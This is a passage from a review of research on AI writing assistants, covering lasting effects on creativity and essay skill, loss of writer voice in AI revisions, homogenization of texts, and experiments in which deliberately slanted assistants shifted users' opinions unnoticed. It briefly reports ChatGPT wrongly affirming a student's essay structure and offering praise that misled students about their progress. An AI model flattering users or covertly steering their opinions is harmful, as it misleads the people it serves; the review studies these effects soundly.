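In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that ran the fractions and reading experiments) reported one of the earliest experiments to wait longer before testing people without AI. They brought 61 students into a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Each day the students spent up to three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then proposed new features for a product, such as VR glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the other 30 worked alone. A month after the experiment, both groups listed uses for a sponge without help.

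Raters who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT scored every idea. On day 6, the ChatGPT group's novelty score for the listing task averaged 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the other group. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a gap that could be due to chance. The two groups' usefulness scores that day were almost equal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the students' creativity returned to its usual level once they lost access to ChatGPT.

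The paper's own figures partly contradict this account. The text reports no significant difference in novelty on day 30, but the table of statistical tests shows the former ChatGPT users ahead by 3.69 points (p = 0.038). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if ChatGPT had made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A separate table gives the groups' average novelty as 2.40 and 2.56, a much smaller gap. Those averages are probably per idea, while the test compared totals. If so, the former ChatGPT users listed more ideas a month later, and their ideas were about as novel on average as the other group's.

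In the tests, the former ChatGPT users also scored higher on the usefulness of their product ideas on day 7 (p = 0.021), although Liu, Zhou and colleagues report no differences that day in their text. They ran 20 tests on data from the days without ChatGPT, and about one should fall below 0.05 by chance, so two such results are weak evidence of a lasting benefit. But both favour the ChatGPT group, so the experiment does not support the idea that five days of use made students less creative.

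More worryingly, the ChatGPT group's ideas in the listing task became more alike while the students had the tool, and on day 30 they were still more alike than the other group's. Liu, Zhou and colleagues turned the ideas into embeddings and measured their average cosine similarity. The two groups started at about the same level, 0.35 for the ChatGPT group and 0.36 for the other, but on day 30 the figures were 0.39 and 0.33.

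A similarity gap of 0.06 is modest, since the control group's own similarity varied between 0.30 and 0.48 depending on the day's object. If ChatGPT had changed how students think, the effect should have been clearest on day 7, but the gap that day was only 0.03. Another measure, how widely the ideas varied in meaning, showed almost no difference in the listing task on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. The students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own during the month, or the sponge may have suited a few stock answers that ChatGPT users had picked up. With only one follow-up task, researchers can't tell whether either explanation is right or the gap arose by chance.

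Listing uses for a brick is also very different from writing, because it involves no argument, sentences or reader. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not ask whether the ideas felt like the students' own. Their experiment, which used a model that is now several generations old, is best read as an early demonstration that help with a task can raise performance without improving what people can do alone.

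### Four months of essays and brain recordings

Probably the best-known study of lasting effects is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), which covered both essay writing and writers' sense of ownership. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. The study lasted four months, but the ChatGPT group wrote only three essays with the tool before the switch.

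In interviews after each session, ChatGPT users reported the least ownership of their essays, and people without tools reported the most. ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from essays they had finished minutes earlier. During the writing, the researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated how closely the signals from different places were connected. The signals were least connected in ChatGPT users.

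When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their signals were still less connected in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as under-engagement, and suggested that people who rely on ChatGPT build up a "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens their own thinking later. On the project's website, they describe the findings as preliminary and note that the participants came from a few neighbouring universities.

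Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more cautious reading of the study in a *Commentary*. They calculated that a design like this needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same formula, even the less demanding and more usual 80% chance would take about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. The fourth session had only 18 people, and some comparisons between essay topics involved just two to four essays per group.

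They also found contradictions in the report of the fourth session. According to the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way. The discussion reverses this order, and the abstract also attributes better recall to the people who switched to ChatGPT. Until the researchers resolve this, the quoting result can't count as evidence for a lasting effect in either direction.

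The fourth session's two groups also differed both in what they had used before and in what they used that day, so a difference between them could come from either. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, and Stanković and colleagues note that practice alone could change their essays or brain activity. To isolate a carry-over effect, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote alone in all four sessions, including on a familiar topic.

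The EEG results are also hard to interpret. The researchers counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections did not necessarily have weak brain activity. Lower connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the report how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests.

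The findings from the first three sessions are better supported. Stanković and colleagues accept that the ChatGPT group quoted their own essays significantly less accurately than the other two groups. The search-engine group did as well as the people with no tools, so using a tool does not by itself make people forget what they wrote. A simpler explanation is that people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. This would also fit the finding that people forget which ideas were their own after working with a chatbot.

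The low ownership participants reported also fits earlier experiments, but it could mean either that they felt less like authors or that they were accurately reporting how much they had written. Stanković and colleagues point out that the interviewers asked how much of the essay was the participant's own. Someone who had taken half of it from ChatGPT might say "half" without feeling any loss. Asking the same question in three sessions can't rule this out.

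### Essays a week later

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes tested carry-over more directly with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an analytical essay about it. Students sat in one of two parallel computer labs, and the researchers randomly chose which lab could use AI. Computers in that lab had ChatGPT with GPT-4o already open, and about two-thirds of the students there used it.

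About a week later, 204 of the students returned. They had not known they would face more tests. Everyone answered ten questions about their topic and spent up to 20 minutes writing a second essay on it from a new prompt, without AI or any other resources. Graders with master's degrees or doctorates, who did not know which lab the students had been in, scored both essays from 0 to 10. A language model also scored them, and the researchers averaged the human and AI scores.

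While students had access to AI, their essays were only slightly better than the other group's, and the difference could have been due to chance. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, the students who had earlier had access to AI scored higher on two of the five qualities graded, by 0.30 standard deviations on style and clarity and 0.26 on relevance to the prompt. Their overall rating was 0.20 higher, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

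Students with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test right after the learning session, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Students in the AI lab were more likely to cheat on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on that test.

These students probably did better because of how they spent the time AI saved. They worked for about as long as the others, but spent 12% less of that time on writing activities and 10% more on reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the task more. A student who has ChatGPT explain how CRISPR works before reading the article may well write a clearer essay about CRISPR the following week.

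That explanation also limits what the result means for writing skill. Both essays were on the same topic, so the second one partly measured how well students understood it, and the experiment can't show that they would have written better about something new. Students also had to stay in the room, where they had little else to do. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to finish coursework sooner could learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute.

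Students who had AI scored better than those who did not, but they rated their own knowledge no higher. When asked how much AI had changed their test scores, they estimated a gain of 3.8 points, close to the 5.1 that the researchers measured. Students who had not had AI thought it would have added 25.2 points. People who have never tried a task both with and without an assistant may greatly overestimate how much it helps them.

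### Augmentation and automation

An average gain can hide opposite results for people who use an assistant in different ways. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sort them into augmentation, where the AI worked with the student, and automation, where it did the work for the student. For example, asking why carbon capture is expensive is augmentation, while asking for 500 words on the subject is automation. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 49% only augmented, 32% only automated, 8% did both, and the rest had only off-topic conversations.

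The table compares each group with students who had no AI. The figures are differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Augmentation, with AI available | Augmentation, a week later | Automation, with AI available | Automation, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall essay quality | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge test | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Students took all the knowledge tests without AI, so in the knowledge-test row "with AI available" means straight after the learning session. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but that advantage had disappeared entirely a week later. Students who had it explain things gained almost nothing on the day, but may have written somewhat better essays a week later.

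The gain of 0.22 could be due to chance, and the groups were small. If about half of the 211 students were in the AI lab, roughly 35 of them augmented and 23 automated. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. Those who automated spent less time on the task, so they may have cared less about it and might have written weaker essays a week later whatever tools they had. But they did no worse a week later than students who had never had AI. In this experiment, having ChatGPT write an essay brought no lasting benefit and no measurable lasting harm.

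Other studies have found harm when people repeatedly hand work over to AI, or hand over tasks they need to practise. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses fell mostly on students who finished their homework unusually fast and scored unusually well on it, which suggests that AI had done it. In the fractions experiments, people who asked for answers also did worse on their own than people who asked for hints. People were not randomly assigned to augment or automate their work in any of these comparisons, but the results agree often enough to make the distinction worth testing on writing tasks.

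Real sessions may not fit neatly into one category. A writer might ask for a draft, reject its argument, and learn from working out why it was wrong. The researchers' definition would class that request as automation, even though the writer went on to examine the draft critically. Whether the writer thinks hard about the reply probably matters more than the kind of request, but it is harder to judge from a log.

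### A semester of first drafts

*A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students learning English in Japan for a semester of about four months. The students wrote five short essays on subjects such as a hobby or their summer plans, drafting each one in class in 15 minutes without AI. One group then revised its drafts using a checklist, while the other used the same checklist to ask ChatGPT for feedback and revised accordingly.

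Thomas and Huntley scored only the unaided first drafts, so each essay after the first tested what students had learned from earlier revisions. They added up scores for length, vocabulary variety, relevance and grammatical accuracy, for a maximum of 4. Both groups improved between the first and fourth essays, by 0.21 points for students who revised alone and 0.17 for those who used ChatGPT. The difference could easily be due to chance. Thomas and Huntley left out the fifth essay because they thought its topic was harder.

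The groups did differ on two components of the score, errors and relevance. By the fourth essay, students who revised alone made about 14 errors per 100 words and the ChatGPT group about 10, although the two groups had started close together. Students who revised alone improved more on relevance, the share of sentences that stuck to the topic. The size of that gap is unclear, because it is 0.55 in the table comparing the groups, but the groups' own gains, 0.26 and 0.18, differ by only 0.08.

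Neither difference is strong evidence about ChatGPT, because the researchers used two existing class groups with different timetables instead of assigning students at random. The ChatGPT group always spent 45 minutes reading in English before it wrote, which could explain why its drafts contained fewer errors. ChatGPT's free version also failed when the whole class tried to use it at once, so students revised at home, where nobody could check whether the other group was using AI too. If some of its students were, any real difference between the groups would look smaller.

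The scoring counts five kinds of grammatical error but does not measure whether an essay is well organized or interesting, so a student whose arguments had become more predictable over the semester would have lost no points. The experiment therefore offers reasonable evidence that three rounds of ChatGPT feedback did not greatly help or harm these students' basic English, but very little evidence about the rest of their writing.

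Thomas and Huntley noticed an effect they had not planned to measure. Students in the ChatGPT group handed in more plagiarized work, both in other class assignments and in the first drafts they were supposed to write alone. The researchers removed those drafts from the data, which may have removed some of the students who relied on ChatGPT most. They give no figures, but the observation suggests that the lasting effect of using an assistant could be a readiness to use it again more than any change in skill.

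### Feeling in control over a school year

None of these experiments shows how a writer's sense of agency develops, though diary studies can come closer. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* mentions a two-week diary study by Kobiella and colleagues. Lou and colleagues report that the young professionals in that study had very different experiences with AI writing tools, despite being in the same demographic group. Two weeks is probably too short to show how those differences change over time.

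Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, followed writers for much longer. They studied 13 second-year English majors in Taiwan during a compulsory 36-week writing course. ("L2" means a second language.) The students wrote six assignments, from a cause-and-effect essay to a research paper. They had to use AI for feedback and could choose whether to use it for drafting, and all of them used ChatGPT for both. They handed in their chat logs with each assignment, and at the end of each semester they wrote reflections answering questions based on Bandura's four properties of agency.

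At the end of the first semester, most students wrote that they were fully in control and used AI only to improve their drafts. By the end of the second, nine of the 13 said they worried about becoming reliant on it. A student the researchers call Peggy first described ChatGPT as "only a tool to improve and polish" what she had drafted. By the end of the year she was asking for its advice too often, and thought it was making her lazy and less creative. She was also paying less attention to spelling, because ChatGPT understood her typos, and often found she had forgotten how to spell a word.

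Ben had the opposite experience. He began cautiously, using ChatGPT for topics and thesis statements, and came to rely on it for wording and revision. In the second semester he noticed that its polished sentences weakened his voice and sense of ownership, so he stopped asking it to fix his writing. Instead, he asked it to explain how a good thesis statement works and give examples, wrote down what he had learned, and applied it to his next assignment. His average grade rose from 85 to 94.

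Peggy and Ben show how the same tool could lead one writer to rely on it more and more and another to develop better habits. Ben's change of approach resembles the move from automation to augmentation. It happened only after he had relied on ChatGPT for some time, so a study that ended after one semester would have recorded him becoming more dependent. But his grades don't show that he could write better alone, because ChatGPT helped him with the graded work and the course also gave credit for how students engaged with AI.

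Chen and Liu interpret the change in the reflections as a gradual loss of control, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that these students became more worried about relying on AI. Students can have that worry and still feel in control. The change may also reflect a difference in prompts, since the second reflections included a question about the advantages and disadvantages of AI feedback, which invites people to mention drawbacks.

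The assignments also changed in the second semester to include a literature review and a research paper, which would probably have led students to seek more help even if their attitude to AI had stayed the same. No comparison group took the course without AI, so it is unclear whether students would have lost confidence in their spelling or creativity anyway. One of the researchers also taught the course, and although taking part didn't affect grades, students may have written what they thought their teacher wanted to read.

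The study does give some detail on why writers could misjudge their own progress. Ko felt that ChatGPT let her complete writing tasks she could not have done alone, and she took its praise as encouragement. When Esther asked it whether her introduction followed a standard academic structure, it said yes, but her teacher disagreed. Another student, May, said that ChatGPT had made her more confident but that she could no longer tell what she could do without its help.

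No one checked these impressions by testing the writers without AI. Peggy may have been right about her spelling, or she may have noticed ordinary mistakes more because she was worried. Teachers could have checked the students' impressions by having them write one essay in class without ChatGPT each semester. Thomas and Huntley did roughly this, but they never asked their students whether they felt in control.

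As the table shows, all five studies have the same gap. Those with the strongest unaided tests did not measure agency or ownership, and the two that followed up on these feelings had few participants and either no unaided test or a disputed one. The only models the researchers name are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both much weaker than the assistants people use now. A better assistant might take over more of the work, or explain it better.

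| Study | Sample | Duration | Unaided test | Agency or ownership measured more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 61 students | Seven days, five of them with ChatGPT for one group | Days 7 and 30 | No, neither measured |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people, 18 in the switch session | Four sessions over four months | Fourth session, for former ChatGPT users | Yes, ownership, in interviews after the sessions |
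| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, 204 of whom returned | One session with up to 35 minutes of AI access | About a week later | No, neither measured |
| Thomas and Huntley | 93 students | One semester, about four months | First draft of each essay | No, neither measured |
| Chen and Liu | 13 students | 36 weeks | None | Yes, agency, in reflections at the end of each semester |

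## Voice: what assistance does to one writer's style and meaning

AI assistance can change a text's voice, meaning the features of style, stance and content that mark it as one person's. Some of these features are on the surface, such as vocabulary, sentence length and rhythm. Others are substantive, such as the writer's position, stories and emphasis. Changing "kids" to "children" alters only the surface, but cutting a story about the writer's grandmother or turning "I doubt it" into "no" alters the substance.

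The same word can be part of a writer's style and part of their meaning. "Perhaps" may be a verbal habit, or it may show how sure the writer is. Software asked only to tidy the wording could therefore slightly change the opinion the text expresses.

The sample essays that Abdulhai and colleagues published from their experiment on money and happiness show that personal details can go missing when AI writes most of an essay. One person who wrote without AI admitted never having been very wealthy and argued from news stories about celebrity divorces. Another quoted the actor Jim Carrey. Two people who had GPT-4o mini write most of their essays cited the same 2010 study of income and happiness, and neither included anything from their own life.

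### Letting the model write the essay

Of the 55 people with access to the model, 27 used it heavily, which generally meant that it generated at least 40% of the text. The researchers checked people's estimates against the chat logs. GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among the 45 people without access. For example, if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

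Heavy users were also much less likely to feel that the essay was in their own voice. The reported test statistic implies a very large effect, with a d of about 1.4, compared with about 0.5 for how creative they felt. But they were as satisfied with their essays as the people without access to the model, and found the writing no easier. The other 28 people, who mostly used the model for information or criticism or ignored it, gave ratings similar to those of the people without access.

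People chose how heavily to use the model, so those with no strong view may have been the most willing to let it write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but their questionnaires asked about AI and writing habits, not about people's views on money. The finding about voice is safer, since few people would expect to recognize their own voice in sentences they did not write.

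One published chat log shows how hard it is to tell where a neutral position came from. The user asked for ideas, and the model listed ten, including that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The user stated this thesis in their own prompt but may have picked it up from the list.

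### Letting the model revise

A more cautious writer might write the draft first and use AI only to revise it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with the 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. The students had received comments from a human expert before revising their own drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five different instructions:

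1. Revise the essay.
2. Rewrite it at a similar length.
3. Revise it for grammar.
4. Finish it, treating the draft as the first paragraph.
5. Expand on its ideas in more detail and depth.

The researchers call the second instruction "minimal" editing, but a model that rewrites an essay when told to rewrite it has not overstepped.

When given the general instruction to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Students revising their own work typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a measure where 0 means that word frequencies did not change, most students scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.48. These are mostly surface changes, but cutting pronouns often removes "I" and the writer's own experience with it.

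The paper claims that the models changed the meaning of essays even when told only to fix the grammar. Figures in its appendix suggest that much of this change came from the expert's comments. With the comments, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays' embeddings by 0.033 and 0.042, respectively. Without them, the figures were 0.012 and 0.013. Some comments concerned a draft's claims and evidence, which gave the models a reason to change more than grammar. In a separate analysis with a different embedding model, the instruction to rewrite moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far as the instruction to fix grammar.

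A writer who asks an AI assistant only to correct the grammar in a draft will probably get back something close to what they wrote. Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so a large shift in an essay's embedding does not prove that its argument changed, and someone has to read the text to find out.

### One edit, line by line

The student who thought that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars also wrote that their gradual arrival would cause "lingering tension" and that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude 3.5 Haiku revised this passage for grammar, probably with access to the expert's comments. It dropped the "perhaps", added a condition to the conclusion, and made two other substantive changes.

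The tension no longer lingers indefinitely. In the revised version it lasts until production costs fall, a claim the student never made.

The other change is more serious, because it reverses the student's reasoning. In the revised version, America is not ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The student had said that the cars' advantages were too small to justify them, but drawbacks that do not outweigh the benefits are a reason to go ahead with them.

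The sentence looks fine at a glance because it is grammatical, uses nearly the same words as the original, and still ends with America not being ready. A student checking for typos could easily approve it. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their argument, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals happen. Newer models may make fewer of them.

### Peer reviews: what reviewers emphasize

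Professionals whose reputations are at stake might check AI-written text more carefully, so Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one AI-generated review, so differences in paper quality can't explain differences between the two sets of reviews.

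According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in its results, 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, differ by only 0.3 points. The smaller gap is more credible because the paper reports the averages behind it.

The reviews also emphasized different things. A language model picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review, using a fixed list of categories. The table shows how often some of these categories appeared, calculated from the paper's figures.

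| Point in the review | Human-written reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

Human reviewers were more than twice as likely as models to complain that a paper was unclear. This may be because people notice when they struggle to follow a paper, while a model can summarize a badly written one without difficulty. If so, a reviewer who has a model write the review may leave out a complaint they would have made themselves.

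The comparison can't show what the reviewers who used AI would have written without it. They may have been busier or less expert than the others, and less likely to comment on clarity anyway. The detection software can also make mistakes. There is good evidence that AI-generated reviews emphasize different things from human ones, but weaker evidence that AI changed any particular reviewer's judgement.

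### Writers who approve the changes

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that the UK adults who mostly left AI-written paragraphs about politics unedited preferred the AI paragraph to the one they had written themselves in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so they were not simply saving effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better.

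Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, however, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when they read the AI-assisted version. Across all the qualities readers rated, such changes were largest when the model had only the writer's numerical rating or bullet points to work from, and about half as large when it had the writer's full paragraph.

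This seems to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that essays became more neutral. The prompts may explain the difference. The UK researchers gave the model the writer's position and told it to write a paragraph, and models may tend to argue a given position more forcefully than the writer would. People writing about money and happiness often asked open questions, which models may tend to answer by presenting both sides. In both cases, the model partly determines how strong an opinion the text expresses.

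Writers did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, rating the idea 35 out of 100 on average. But when the researchers warned another group about this and other effects, people edited no more often and liked the AI paragraphs just as much. Writers may not recognize an exaggerated version of their own view as extreme, since they agree with it.

The researchers also tested two ways to reduce the exaggeration by changing the software. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not help significantly. Generating several paragraphs and selecting the one closest to the writer's predicted stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the selected paragraphs also sounded less confident and less clear.

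### Assistants with a built-in slant

Researchers have also tested whether assistants designed to favour one side change writers' own opinions. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to be either positive or critical about social media.

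Independent raters judged the posts sentence by sentence. Compared with writers who had no assistant, those with the positive assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this, because the fastest writers moved furthest towards the assistant's view. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, plenty of time for about five sentences, also moved towards it.

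In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people might then have felt committed to them. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and these recalled opinions also shifted towards the assistant's side, by about 14% of a standard deviation. Some people seem to have adjusted their memory to fit their new opinion, so writers may be unable to tell whether an assistant has changed their mind.

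Newer experiments from the same research group, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found a larger shift. More than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 5-point scale than those who did not. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved closer, even though this group probably included many who disagreed with the assistant.

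Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American for its article *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not keep their attitudes from shifting.

These results suggest that reading the suggestions may be enough to change someone's opinion. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) supports this. Its 2,004 participants looked at mock search results and wrote nothing, but those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who did not. A writer could therefore type every word of an essay and still express an opinion that the assistant had influenced, which counting the AI's words would not reveal.

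### Rewording the sentence and keeping the idea

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this influence works while people write. The researchers asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking. Many had been forming an idea when a suggestion appeared, and they stopped to decide whether they agreed with it. They went from working out what they thought about social media to judging whether the suggested sentence was acceptable.

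People often edited the suggestions they accepted so that the text would sound like them. They replaced "however" with "but", shortened sentences, or added an example from their own lives. They usually kept the idea, and one participant described the result as the same ideas written differently. These writers protected their style while the assistant supplied some of the ideas, so even people who know them well might not notice its contribution.

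Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that they wrote about it were about four times as high. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already written, so someone who had started a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, so the suggestions must have caused part of the pattern.

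Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggestions that criticized it because they "weren't wrong". This shows how someone can approve every sentence and still end up with a text that does not represent them. The writer may agree with each criticism, but an overall view depends on how much weight the good and bad points get, and the assistant offered points from only one side.

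### Lost control or a changed mind?

A writer who accepts such changes may have lost control of the text, so that it no longer reflects what they think. Or the assistant may have persuaded them, in which case the text reflects their new view. People regularly change their minds while writing, often because of something they have read or an editor's comment, and few people would say that a writer persuaded by a good editor had lost their voice.

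The student's essay on self-driving cars would be a clear case of lost control. If the student had approved the revised passage, they would presumably still have believed that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, because the edit gave them no reason to change their mind.

The paragraphs about politics are harder to classify. Writers who said the AI version reflected their opinion better may have meant that it put an existing view into better words. If that were the whole explanation, readers should have understood the writers better, but the researchers found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate compared with what the writers had said about themselves. Some writers may have moved towards the stronger view as they read it. The researchers recorded each writer's position at the start, so a second rating after the editing would have helped settle the question.

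In the experiments with slanted assistants, writers' opinions shifted, at least for as long as the survey took. Whether they changed their minds in the ordinary sense depends on how the shift came about. Someone who reads a newspaper with a known political slant can allow for it, but most of these writers thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no reason to look for the missing arguments. They may have reasoned well from a one-sided selection of evidence.

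Researchers could separate these explanations by privately asking writers for their opinion before the task, just after it and a month later. Suppose a writer rates their support for a policy at 60 out of 100, then approves a paragraph that readers place at 75. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Writer's rating just afterwards | A month later | After learning about the slant and reading the other side |
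|---|---|---|---|
| Lost control of the text | 60 | 60 | Wants to correct the paragraph |
| Temporary influence | 75 | 60 | Moves back towards 60 |
| Changed mind | 75 | 75 | Stands by the paragraph and can defend it |

The last column matters because an opinion can last without being well founded. Suppose a writer still says 75 a month later, then hears the arguments the assistant left out. If the answer drops to 60, the writer was relying on the assistant's selection of evidence. If it stays at 75, the writer has a strong claim to the opinion, wherever it came from.

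The evidence so far covers only the first part of this test. The 2023 experiment used GPT-3 and surveyed people within a session that lasted about six minutes on average, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted even a day. Repeated use could strengthen the effect if people see the same slant every time they write about a subject, or weaken it if they come to recognize the slant. Of Bhat and colleagues' 19 participants, three found the suggestions intrusive and resisted them, others trusted the assistant more as they went on, and two began accepting suggestions before they finished reading them.

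## Diversity: how alike many writers' texts become

Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike. It is a property of a collection, so nobody can detect it from a single essay. The student whose "perhaps" disappeared in revision lost a little of their voice. If a model removed such expressions of doubt from ten thousand essays, the essays would also become more alike, even if each one read better.

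### How every text can improve while variety falls

Suppose four writers score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a style scale, where a low score means short, choppy sentences and a high score means long, dense ones. Readers like the middle of the scale best. The average score is 5. A common measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the average:

variance = (3² + 1² + 1² + 3²) / 4 = 5

Now suppose all four use an assistant that moves each text 20% of the way towards 5. The scores become 2.6, 4.2, 5.8 and 7.4. Every text is closer to what readers like, so every text has improved, but the variance has fallen to 3.2, a drop of 36%. In general, if the assistant moves each text a fraction p of the way, every distance from the average shrinks by the factor 1 − p, and the variance shrinks by the square of that factor:

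new variance = (1 − p)² × old variance

Texts can become more alike without moving towards their average. If the assistant moved every score 20% of the way towards 9, the average would rise to 5.8 and the variance would still fall by 36%. If it instead added one point to every score, the average would rise to 6 and the variance would stay at 5. A change in how people write on average therefore doesn't show that they write more alike.

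The effect also depends on how many people use the assistant. If only the writers at 6 and 8 used an assistant that moved their texts 20% of the way towards 10, the variance would rise to about 6.1, because their texts would move away from those of the other two writers. Assistants could make a community's writing more varied while only some people use them and less varied once nearly everyone does.

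### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known statement of this problem is *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each person to write alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Writers could not paste the ideas into their stories. Another 600 people then rated the stories without being told about the AI.

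Readers rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher on novelty than stories by people writing alone, and 9.0% higher on usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores for unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

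Readers found the assisted stories more novel even though the stories resembled each other more. Each reader saw only six stories, so they couldn't tell that dozens of others shared a premise. An editor reading 300 submissions might notice the similarity.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. They warn of a downward spiral in which writers see that AI ideas earn better ratings, use them more, and narrow the pool of stories further. Their experiment doesn't show such a spiral, since each person wrote one very short story with a 2023 model that they couldn't steer. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows mathematically how repeated use of a shared assistant could make each writer easier to understand while making the population's language less varied,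 but real writers may not behave like those in its model.

### Who plans the story

How people divide the work with an assistant affects how alike their texts become. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, the next day, another with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working on the second story. The table shows how similar the stories in each group were, measured as the average cosine similarity between a story and the rest of its group.

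| Way of working | Similarity |
|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.647 |
| Student planned, ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Student and ChatGPT worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT planned, drafted and edited, student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

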